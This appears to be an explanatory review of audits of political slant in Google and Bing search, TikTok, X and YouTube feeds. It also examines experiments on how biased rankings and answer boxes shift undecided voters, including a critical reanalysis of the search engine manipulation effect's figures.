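Two audits from 2025 are relevant to these questions, but both used automated browsers, so neither can update the comparison between what real partisans see and what they choose. For *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025) searched Google and Bing before the 2024 US election, using neutral queries such as "elections united states" and the names of candidates from each party. They collected 305,901 results from several states and classified the news outlets with ratings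 from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

About half of the news sources leaned left whatever the query, while 15% to 35% leaned right. This could be the kind of common slant that the two-wave study would miss. But this compares the results with an even split between left and right, not with the coverage available, and the researchers did not analyse whether the articles favoured either candidate. They also suggest that the search engines may have ranked some right-leaning outlets lower because of controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election.

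Right-leaning outlets were about ten percentage points more common in searches for Republican candidates than for Democratic ones. In the monthly searches on Bing, the predicted share of left-leaning outlets was 61.2% for Democratic names and 52.5% for Republican ones. Location mattered much less than the query, and searches from Los Angeles did not return more left-leaning sources than searches from Dallas.

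Google's news box was far less stable than the ordinary links. The share of left-leaning sources in it was 13.5 percentage points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones on 3 November 2024, but 17.8 points lower the next day. An auditor who collected the box on only one of those days could have found a difference in either direction.

The other audit challenges the earlier finding that browsing history has no effect. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) used bots in spring 2024 to search Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for topics related to the Israel-Palestine conflict. The bots appeared to be in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. Some first visited 20 news articles about either the conflict or subjects such as films and recipes. Results varied more among bots with a browsing history, but the increase was statistically significant only for Google.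 None of these bots had a Google account, and Google says it personalizes results only for people who are logged in.

This is a reason to test browsing history again, but not yet evidence of a partisan filter bubble. Differences also grew between bots with the same kind of profile, so some of the increase may be noise or may come from the particular articles each bot visited. More importantly, the browsing histories differed by subject, and no bot read only pro-Israel or only pro-Palestinian articles, so the experiment could not show whether Google reinforces a reader's views. The leaning of the news results also varied with the bots' location, which could matter more for an international conflict than for a US election.

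### Which queries should an auditor use?

If a query's wording affects results more than the user's identity does, the choice of queries can determine an audit's outcome. This strengthens Mustafaraj and colleagues' objection to audits that search only for politicians' names.

However, searches worded differently can still return similar sources. According to Makhortykh and colleagues, Trielli and Diakopoulos gathered search terms from the two parties' voters, and Google returned a similar selection of mainstream sources for both sets. But Makhortykh's team also cites a 2023 study by Norocel and Lewandowski as an example of right-leaning queries leading to more anti-migration results. The effect probably depends on the topic, including whether mainstream outlets use the same words as partisans.

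Researchers can isolate the effect of a query's wording by holding the topic fixed. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) does this by comparing the headlines that three news search engines return for left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral queries on 57 debate topics. Neutral queries are worth testing too, because they can return partisan material. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), the share of results for neutral queries that named a politician, party or political group ranged from 7% for Bing in the EU to 59% for Google in the US.

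These designs show how a search engine responds to a given wording, but not how many people use that wording. To estimate what partisans see, an auditor has to know what real people type. This is even more important for a chatbot that adapts to a whole conversation. But searches can contain names and other private details, so Robertson and colleagues could not release their participants' individual data, and anyone who wants to repeat the study has to recruit a new panel.

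## What do fake accounts reveal about social media feeds?

Partisans who type the same words into Google seem to get much the same results, so a search auditor can learn a lot by choosing the right queries. A social media feed has no query, and the platform picks posts or videos based on what it has recorded about the account, including how the user reacted to earlier picks. To test how a feed treats a Democrat or a Republican, an auditor needs an account with a history, and auditors usually create a fake user to get one.

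### The steps of a sock-puppet audit

TikTok's For You page is a good place to see the method, because it plays one recommended video after another and leaves users little to choose. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, repeated the same procedure every week from 30 April to early November 2024:

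1. Create accounts. Each week the team opened 21 new ones and used VPN servers and a GPS-faking app to place them in New York, Texas or Georgia.
2. Give the accounts a political history. For one day, nine accounts watched up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos each and nine watched up to 400 Republican-aligned ones. Three control accounts, all in Georgia, skipped this step.
3. Let them browse. For six days each account watched whatever the For You page played, ten videos at a time, with hour-long breaks to avoid TikTok's bot detection.
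4. Record the feed, including the English transcript of each video that had one.
5. Label the items. Three language models voted on whether a video was political and which party it supported or attacked. This worked only for videos with transcripts, which were 22.8% of the different videos recommended.
6. Compare the feeds. The team paired Republican and Democratic accounts from the same state and week, and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter one.

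Of 567 runs, 323 were usable. Most of the others failed because TikTok shut down the bots or internet outages stopped them. The final version of the paper, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), reports that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side, and most of it attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans.

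The researchers tested whether the gap could arise because Republican videos were more popular, without the feed favouring either party. They simulated 48 rules that recommended videos in proportion to public measures such as likes, shares, comments and followers. None came close to producing the observed tilt, and most of the measures would have favoured Democrats. This is better evidence of slant than the raw gap, though TikTok also has measures that outsiders can't see, such as how long people keep watching.

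The accounts' political history is the weaker part of the design. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges that the supply of partisan videos was uneven between the parties and that some of this imbalance carried over into the experiment. One party's accounts may therefore have sent TikTok a clearer signal than the other's, and an algorithm that treated both parties alike could then have given the accounts with the clearer signal a more partisan feed.

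### Separating who users are from what they do

Platforms also know or guess a user's age, gender and location, which usually correlate with behaviour. If one fake account has an older person's birth date and likes conservative posts, while another has a younger person's and likes liberal ones, the auditor can't tell whether the birth dates or the likes caused any difference between their feeds. Comparing real people's feeds has the same problem.

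Morosini and colleagues designed their audit of X to separate the two. They wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning, using US census data and a Pew Research Center scheme that sorts Americans into nine political groups. GPT-4o controlled how the accounts behaved, following a fixed set of instructions for each persona.

Eighty accounts followed each persona's instructions. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 20. In one group, the profile matched the persona. In each of the other three, one attribute that X could see or infer differed from the persona: the location (which X could infer from the internet address), the birth date, or the gender suggested by the display name.

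One persona, for example, was a very conservative man from Nevada, aged between 30 and 49. Twenty of his accounts connected from Texas, 20 gave an age over 65, and 20 had a woman's name. But the model's instructions for all 80 still described the man from Nevada. If *Y* is an outcome such as the share of right-leaning posts, *π* is the fixed rule for behaving, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are two versions of the profile, the platform's response to the profile is

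response = E[*Y* | *s*₁, *π*] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, *π*]

where E means the expected average. An ordinary audit changes *π* and *s* together. Holding *π* constant does not mean that every account clicks on the same things. If X shows different posts to the "older" accounts, the model has different posts to react to, and its reactions shape what X shows next. The formula counts this whole chain as part of X's response.

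The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account first chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. It then had eight scheduled sessions a day of about ten minutes, four on the algorithmic For You feed and four on the chronological Following feed. GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Its instructions encouraged it to do something active at least once every five posts, so that X had data to learn from.

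The accounts were shown posts over 200,000 times, which is only about 180 times per account over 24 days, few for such a full schedule. X interrupted some sessions by temporarily locking accounts. The team labelled toxic posts with existing software and used a language model to label political and polarizing ones, after checking the model against 200 posts labelled by hand.

Morosini and colleagues then calculated how much more common each type of post was in the algorithmic feed:

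amplification = (average share in For You / average share in Following − 1) × 100%

Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed. They were 23.3% more common in For You, which works out at about 18.4% of posts there. The table gives the results for all accounts and for each side. An asterisk marks an effect the team could not distinguish from zero.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
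|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

X's algorithm increased right-leaning posts by almost the same proportion for left-leaning and right-leaning users. This looks more like a slant that applies to everyone than a filter bubble, and the study of Google searches by Robertson's team could not rule out that kind of slant. Right-leaning users' feeds were closer to a filter bubble, because the algorithm also showed them fewer left-leaning posts.

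The amplification figures use the Following feed as a baseline. That feed had more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones, even though most of the personas leaned left. The accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so the baseline may already include some of X's influence, which the amplification figures don't measure. The news after Donald Trump's victory may also have contributed to the imbalance. Because For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, amplification reflects which posts X adds as well as how it ranks them.

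Averaged over all personas, the profile changes seemed to make little difference. Only two of 18 effects were statistically significant. Accounts that appeared older got slightly more toxic posts from the algorithm, and accounts that appeared to be in more urban states got fewer polarizing ones. Neither effect remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The averages hid differences between personas. Changing the apparent gender, for example, could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another, so the effects cancelled out. For each type of post, the researchers tested all the persona-level effects together and could reject the hypothesis that every effect was zero. Of the 252 individual effects, 26 were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. With only 20 accounts in each group, nobody can tell which of the 26 are real, and Morosini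 and colleagues call this part exploratory. The results are still a good reason not to take an average of zero as proof that a platform treats every group alike.

### Do real users see the same tilt?

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied real users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers recruited active US users through YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds.

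Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3.1% more common. The conservative increase is close to the 23.3% that Morosini and colleagues found with fake accounts more than a year later. Both studies also found that the algorithm gave people on the left more right-leaning content. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one.

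However, the feeds were very different. In the real users' chronological feeds, 32.0% of posts were liberal and 14.6% conservative, whereas the fake accounts were shown more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. The two teams labelled posts differently, which may explain some of this, but it would be unwise to assume that the fake accounts' feeds match what Americans see on X. Fake accounts seem much more useful for measuring what the algorithm adds to a feed than for estimating what an ordinary feed contains.

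Other audits support a tilt to the right on X, though their findings differ on who sees what. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) used 120 fake accounts to collect over 9 million tweets in October and November 2024. Even accounts that followed nobody got a right-leaning feed by default. But left-leaning accounts saw less from the other side, not more. Those accounts were passive, and the researchers defined each account's politics by whom it followed, so X had less behaviour to respond to than in the audit by Morosini's team.

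The tilt also existed before Elon Musk owned Twitter. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Twitter's first algorithmic feed, introduced in 2016, which found that it already favoured right-wing content. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a smaller audit of the old Twitter by Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021) instead found that the algorithm showed fake accounts more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources popular with both parties.

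### Does the tilt change what people think?

Fake accounts can't show whether a feed changes people's opinions, so testing this requires real users. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change.

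Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The difference on the same index was 0.017 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A small sample probably doesn't explain this, because this half of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other half.

This may explain a puzzling result from the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. The switch changed the political content these users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Other studies from the same collaboration found that like-minded content was common on Meta's platforms, but they also found no effect on attitudes.

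The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues argue that an algorithm can have a lasting effect by changing whom people follow. In their study, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and may also keep the opinions they formed while using it.

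The explanation fits the data from X, but it hasn't been shown to hold for Facebook, where researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who had been using the site without it. People who choose a chronological feed may also be easier to influence in some way that the survey didn't measure. The difference remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar traits, but they acknowledge that reweighting can't rule out differences in personality. The X experiment does establish that seeing no change after an algorithm is turned off is weak evidence that the feed never had an effect.

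### YouTube: more partisan than what?

Two large audits of YouTube seem to contradict each other. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each one watch 30 seconds of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from left to right. They then recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations from a fixed starting video.

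The researchers placed each video on the political scale, from −1 to 1, based on who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known liberal and conservative accounts those people followed, then combined the two counts with a formula like the one for domain scores.

The recommendations matched the political slant of the videos each fake account was trained on, and following those recommendations led to increasingly partisan and radical videos. The effect was strongest for accounts trained on right-leaning videos.

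Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) object in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that such a result does not show what the recommender caused, because someone who watches far-right videos might have kept watching them without any recommendations. They therefore took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a panel run by the ratings company Nielsen, deliberately including many who watched a lot of far-right content.

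For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. Of the other three, one always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar recommendation, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that followed the person. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

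In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching what a moderate person had watched. The partisan recommendations in the sidebar faded within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They faded more slowly on the homepage, where some far-right recommendations remained after 90 moderate videos.

The two main results can both be true. Suppose that 0 is the political centre, a user's own choices average 0.20, and YouTube's recommendations to that user average 0.12. The recommendations lean towards the user's side, as Haroon and colleagues found, but are more moderate than the user's own choices, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues found. Whether the recommender pushes people towards the extremes depends on whether it is compared with a neutral page or with what they would have picked themselves.

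The second baseline comes closer to measuring cause, but the people in the panel made their choices on YouTube itself, with its recommendations on the screen. Earlier recommendations may therefore have shaped some of what the study counts as their own preference. The audits also differed in that Haroon's puppets were not logged in, and tests by Hosseinmardi's team showed that YouTube's recommendations follow a viewer's history differently for logged-in accounts. Both sets of results are several years old, and YouTube could have changed its system since.

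### Are the fake users realistic enough?

A simple bot that likes every post with a certain hashtag doesn't behave much like a person, so some audits let a language model make the decisions. The audit of X does this, and so does *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), which uses a model to predict how a user with given interests and opinions would respond to each video.

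Language models may still react to posts in ways that people wouldn't. Morosini and colleagues answer that their demographic comparisons only need a user who follows the same rule in every group and is active enough for X to personalize the feed, even if that user isn't realistic. This argument works for comparisons between accounts with the same persona, but less well for the amplification figures, as the researchers admit, because the model's habits may influence what X recommends. The similar result from real users addresses that concern better than any argument about the model.

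The accounts' histories can be unrealistic too. Few people watch 400 partisan videos in a day. In the Nielsen panel, only 1.12% of the viewing histories consisted mostly of far-right content. An audit that trains puppets entirely on such content may describe those few people fairly well, but it provides little evidence about the average viewer. Replaying real histories solves much of this problem, if a company will share its panel data. Even then, Hosseinmardi's team had to compress several months of viewing into two or three days, and could not rule out that this affected the recommendations.

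The training may also fail, in which case an audit would find no difference between Democratic and Republican accounts even on a biased platform. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checked for this after training 25 accounts, by examining about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether they reflected the intended politics. The researchers collected the videos without playing them, since playing them would have trained the accounts further.

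### How long do the findings last?

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits of how TikTok personalizes its feed. The earlier audits used the same kind of fake accounts, though they did not study politics. The attempt took about nine person-months. One earlier team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to another team's code no longer worked. The published descriptions left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video. TikTok had also changed, and about a quarter of the items in the feed were now advertisements.

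The team ran its bots in January and February 2025, more than three years after the first of the audits. Watching videos for longer now had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did. Two accounts that behaved identically were also shown less similar videos. The average similarity, measured by shared hashtags, was 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier audit.

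The choice of measure could reverse a result. Personalized feeds should contain more niche videos, so the average popularity of the videos should fall over time. It fell by 2% for accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer and by 38% for their controls, so the controls' feeds seemed more personalized by this measure. Measured by hashtags, however, only the accounts that watched for longer showed signs of personalization.

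After the experiment, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The records contained viewing histories but lacked likes and follows for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received some of the signals that the audit was supposed to test. A researcher who didn't request the records would have concluded that likes have little effect.

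The team ran most of its tests only once, and the earlier audits also had flaws, so the results are not strong evidence that TikTok now gives more weight to watching than to following. They are better evidence that a single audit of this kind can't settle the question. Mosnar and colleagues recommend publishing complete code and data, and repeating audits regularly so that researchers can separate changes in the algorithm from changes in the available videos.

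The rightward tilt on X has held up better. Studies from before and after Musk's takeover have found it, with both real and fake users. One likely reason is that the main comparison uses two feeds from the same account in the same period. If the news changes or conservatives start posting more, both feeds are affected. When audits from different years are compared, such changes would look like a change in the algorithm.

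Even a good comparison needs to be repeated, and platforms can prevent researchers from doing so. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue their TikTok audit past the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but stronger bot detection ended their data collection on 11 November 2024. Mosnar's team could not run its audit in Italy because TikTok banned the bots too quickly. X has since published code for its recommendation system, but without the trained model and the data it runs on, outsiders can't use the code to check whether the tilt that Morosini and colleagues measured in November 2024 is still there.

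## How far can a slanted ranking or a slanted answer move opinion?

An audit can show that a system leans to one side, but not whether the lean changes anyone's mind. Gauthier and colleagues could test this on X because the platform lets users choose between two feeds. Google offers no such choice, so researchers have built imitation search engines and ranked the results themselves.

The best-known experiments of this kind are the five reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which had 4,556 participants in total. The psychologist Robert Epstein ran them with Ronald Robertson, who later led several of the Google audits. SEME is the shift in opinion among undecided people after they use search results ranked to favour one side. The paper still matters in politics, and Epstein (2023) included it in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

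### Five experiments with a mock search engine

Participants first read short biographies of the candidates, then rated each candidate and said who they would vote for if the election were that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, a mock search engine with 30 real search results over five pages. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

In one experiment, all participants had access to the same web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw the pages most favourable to one candidate first and those most favourable to the opponent last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

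Four of the experiments used American participants and the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Hardly any of the participants knew either candidate, which is why Epstein and Robertson chose that election. The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, with undecided voters who had not yet cast their ballots and who knew all three main candidates well. Each of the three groups in India got a ranking that favoured a different candidate, so there was no neutral control group.

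Epstein and Robertson summarised each experiment with a figure they called vote manipulation power (VMP). If *x* people in the biased groups combined chose the candidate their ranking favoured before the search, and *x*′ did so afterwards, then

VMP = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

The last column of the table divides the same gain by everyone who saw a biased ranking.

| Experiment | People with a biased ranking | Supporters of the favoured candidate, before and after | VMP | Gain as a share of those people |
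|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, third | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The online experiment is the most convincing of the American ones because of its size. Before the search, between 45% and 48% of each group preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 70% of the people whose ranking favoured her supported her, compared with 54% of the control group and 33% of those whose ranking favoured Abbott. Because participants were assigned their rankings at random, the order of the results must have caused most of that spread.

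### What does a VMP of 48% mean?

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticises the measure in *Watching the watchers*, an essay for the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Each group in the first San Diego experiment had 34 people. Gillard's supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose ranking favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose ranking favoured him. The measure divides these 15 new supporters by the original 31, which gives 48%, but they were only 22% of the 68 people who saw a biased ranking. A reader who hears "48%" will probably think that half of the undecided voters changed their minds.

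Zweig objects that VMP adds up the effects of two opposite manipulations, although anyone rigging an election would favour only one candidate. Adding them also hides how unequal the effects were in this experiment, where 14 of the 15 new supporters were Gillard's. Abbott gained one supporter from the ranking designed to help him and three in the control group, so there is no evidence that the ranking helped him.

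With three candidates, the measure can give nonsensical results. Zweig imagines three groups of 600 people, where each candidate starts with 200 supporters in each group. If the favoured candidate rises to 420 in every group, that candidate gains 660 supporters in total on a base of 600, a "power" of 110%.

Zweig also rejects the formula that Epstein and Robertson use to estimate the largest winning margin that a search engine could overturn. If *i* is the proportion of voters with internet access and *u* is the proportion of those voters who are undecided, the formula is

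*W* = *i* × *u* × VMP

With 80% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 25%, *W* is 2%. The criticism goes too far here, because VMP is a reasonable estimate of the change in the *margin* among undecided voters if there are two candidates, the voters start out evenly split and a ranking works about equally well for either side. Suppose 100 undecided voters split 50–50 and 19 of them then switch to the same candidate. The vote becomes 69–31, a margin of 38 points, and the VMP is 19/50, also 38%. The two figures match because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, which moves the margin by two votes.

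The proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed is only about half as large as VMP, so the formula doesn't justify Epstein and Robertson's description of VMP as that proportion.

### Where the "20%" and the "80%" come from

According to the paper's abstract, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". But the experiment in India, the only one held during a real campaign, had a VMP of 10.6%. As a share of all 2,150 participants, the gain was 3.6%. It ranged from 2.3% for Arvind Kejriwal to 4.2% for Narendra Modi.

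Zweig traces the 20% to a second calculation from the same experiment. Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people with what they called oppositional responses, and vote manipulation power (VMP) rose to 19.8%. They argued that a search engine able to customise its rankings would not show biased rankings to people who react against them.

This step can be reconstructed from the published counts. Leaving out the 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidates lowers those candidates' support before the search from 728 to 672. Their support afterwards is still 805, so the gain is 133, or 19.8% of 672. The higher figure therefore counts the 133 people who moved towards the favoured candidates but not the 56 who moved away.

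This would be a mistake even if some voters do react against a biased ranking. When researchers ask undecided people the same question twice, some will change their answers for no particular reason, in both directions. If the rankings had no effect and 56 people drifted each way, the true VMP would be zero, but removing those who drifted away from the favored candidate would raise it to 56/672, or 8.3%. To drop the right people, a search engine would also have to identify them in advance, whereas the researchers identified them by their final votes.

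The 80% is the VMP of one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig wrongly places it in the Indian experiment, where the highest figure that Epstein and Robertson mention is 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala. But the main criticism is sound, because anyone who calculates VMP for enough overlapping subgroups will find some very high values by chance, particularly in small subgroups. The uncertainty range for the moderate Republicans ran from 62.5% to 97.5%. At the bottom of the list, people with household incomes of $40,000 to $49,999 had a VMP of 22.5%, which no one has attributed to their income.

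In the American experiments from 2015, biased rankings produced a net shift of between 16% and 28% of the people who saw them, who were all choosing between candidates they didn't know. Among voters who knew the candidates, the net shift was about 4%. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, still incorrectly describes the 2015 experiments as showing that biased results can easily shift the preferences of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters.

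### Does the effect replicate?

The basic effect has held up, though mostly in studies by the people who discovered it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments on the 2015 British election with 3,600 participants, most of them American. One experiment, with 1,200 people, repeated the earlier online experiment and found a VMP of 39.0%, close to the original 37.1%. The other two added warnings about the bias. The team also measured the slant of its rankings with the formulas of Kulshrestha and colleagues. On a scale from −5 to 5, the ranking bias was −2.86 for David Cameron's group and 2.83 for Ed Miliband's. This slant is very large because every result on the first two pages favoured the same candidate.

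Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, studied opinions on issues rather than candidates, using data from March 2016. They recruited people without strong beliefs about artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay, and showed them rankings that favoured one view. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number of people holding the favoured view rose from 124 to 155, an increase of 25.0%. That net gain was 12.6% of the 246 people in the biased groups. The increases for the other two topics were 30.9% and 17.8%. Epstein and Li did not measure whether the new opinions lasted beyond the session.

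A persistent criticism of SEME is that voters hear from many sources and one search can hardly compete with months of campaigning. Epstein answers that people may see similarly slanted results hundreds of times, so a single session could understate the effect. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested this in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* by giving some participants three rounds of biased content instead of one. They did not preregister the study (publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data).

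That study's May 2016 search experiment used Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates. The VMP was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. A separate group that searched only once had a VMP of 11.5%. Two further experiments in 2024 used Australian politicians whom the American participants did not know. Negative news alerts in an imitation of Twitter produced a VMP of 49.7% after the first round and 69.1% after the third. Spoken answers from an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa raised the VMP from 72.1% to 98.6%.

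Repetition increased the effect, but by less each time. The experiment used three rounds of one-sided content with nobody arguing back, so it is a poor model of a campaign in which the other side also advertises, friends disagree and the news changes.

Voters' prior knowledge seems to matter far more. The VMP after a single search was between 10% and 15% in the two search experiments with well-known candidates, but 37% in the large online study with the Australian candidates. Within that study, people who said they were familiar with the candidates had a VMP of 19.3%, against 38.7% for everyone else. Most voters in a national election know who the main candidates are, so the lower figures are the better guide to such elections. The higher figures may be relevant to a contest for county judge or an obscure ballot measure, where a search may be the first thing a voter reads on the subject.

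### Who notices the slant?

Epstein and Robertson asked people whether anything about the search results had "bothered" them, then searched the written explanations for words such as "biased" or "slanted". They did not ask directly about bias because a leading question would have encouraged people to say yes. In the first San Diego experiment, 25% of the people with a biased ranking showed awareness of the bias. The researchers then disguised it by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page. When this result was in fourth place, 15% showed awareness of the bias, and when it was in third place, nobody did.

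With the same disguise, 8.6% of participants in the larger online experiment noticed the slant, as did 0.5% in India. Without a disguise, the proportion can be much higher. In Epstein and Li's experiments, between 28.6% and 50.3% of participants noticed, depending on the topic.

All these figures are minimums, because someone who saw the slant but wasn't bothered by it, or who described it in unexpected words, counts as unaware. The figures are therefore better evidence that few people complained about the slant than that few noticed it.

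Noticing the slant did not seem to protect people from it. In the American online experiment, the VMP was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. In 2017 the gap was wider, at 67.9% against 36.8%. Epstein's explanation is that people trust the order of search results so much that they take a visible preference for one candidate as a sign that the candidate is better. But people who read more of the pages may also have had more chances both to notice the slant and to be persuaded by it. Participants were not assigned to notice the slant or miss it, so the comparison can't separate these two explanations.

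The 2017 study did assign warnings at random, so its results are better evidence. A banner saying that the rankings favoured a named candidate cut VMP from 39.0% to 22.1%. Adding a label to each result showing whom it favoured cut VMP to 13.8%, and people who saw these labels spent more time on lower-ranked pages. Warnings therefore help a good deal, though even a blunt one left about a third of the effect. Only alternating the two sides' results removed it, which is nearly true by definition, because an alternating list favours neither side.

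### Is it the order, or what people read?

In all these experiments, the ranking both put one side first and filled the first page with that side's material. Since most people never look much further, someone with a pro-Gillard ranking mainly read pro-Gillard pages. In a review of search engine users' cognitive biases, Azzopardi distinguishes an order effect, in which readers give more weight to a page because it ranks highly, from an exposure effect, in which they adopt whichever view makes up most of what they read.

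In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to isolate the effect of result order in a preregistered experiment. They recruited people with mild opinions on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each of the 364 participants in the final sample saw ten search results, five on each side. The ranking had little, moderate or extreme bias. In the extreme version, all five results for one side came above all five for the other.

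After at least two minutes with the results, 70% of participants changed their answer on a seven-point scale. The average change was about one point and did not differ significantly between the three rankings. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it made one.

The result is less damaging to SEME than it sounds, because Draws and colleagues analysed the size of each person's change in opinion and ignored its direction. They did this because half of the biased rankings favoured one side and half the other, though they had originally planned to use direction as well. But a ranking can affect which way people move without making them move further. If everyone moves by one point, the average size is one whether they all move towards the top results or in random directions.

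In an analysis the team had not planned in advance, opinions did shift in the direction of the top results when bias was extreme. People whose top results supported a claim moved 0.50 points towards it, while those whose top results opposed it moved 0.17 points away. With little bias, the two groups hardly differed. The order also changed what people read, with supporting pages making up 74% of clicks when they came first and 32% when they came last.

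Two further results suggest that most of the effect comes from which pages people open. People moved further towards the claim when a larger share of the pages they opened supported it, with a correlation of 0.34. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, it made no difference which side came first. This evidence is exploratory, and the sample was lopsided, with 209 of the 364 people answering the question about obesity. Epstein and Li list the experiment among the full or partial replications of SEME, which is hard to reconcile with its main result.

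The most plausible explanation is that rank affects which pages people open, and reading those pages changes their minds. If so, SEME depends on the balance of what people read and should carry over to chatbots, perhaps more strongly. If it depended instead on a learned trust in whatever comes first on a list, it would tell us little about a system that has no list. The effect could be stronger in chatbots because a search user who distrusts the first result can scroll down to the other side, while a chatbot user gets a single text and doesn't see the arguments it omits.

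### A single answer with no list

Epstein's group turned to single answers shortly before ChatGPT appeared. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported three experiments with 1,736 Americans, again using Australian elections. The researchers wrote the fixed answers themselves, without a language model.

The first experiment placed an answer box above search results that favoured the same candidate. VMP was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. People did open fewer results when the box was present, 3.35 on average compared with 4.25 without it. The researchers overstate the experiment's findings in their discussion when they describe the box as increasing the impact of the results beneath it.

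In the second experiment, the search results alternated evenly between the candidates and only the box was biased. The VMP was 38.6%, about as high as for an entire biased ranking in the earlier studies. The box openly called one candidate "the better candidate" and supported this with a quotation or two. Participants' votes shifted toward the candidate the box favoured, but their ratings of how much they liked and trusted the candidates didn't shift significantly. One might expect this from people who have no real preference and take the nearest hint when a researcher makes them choose.

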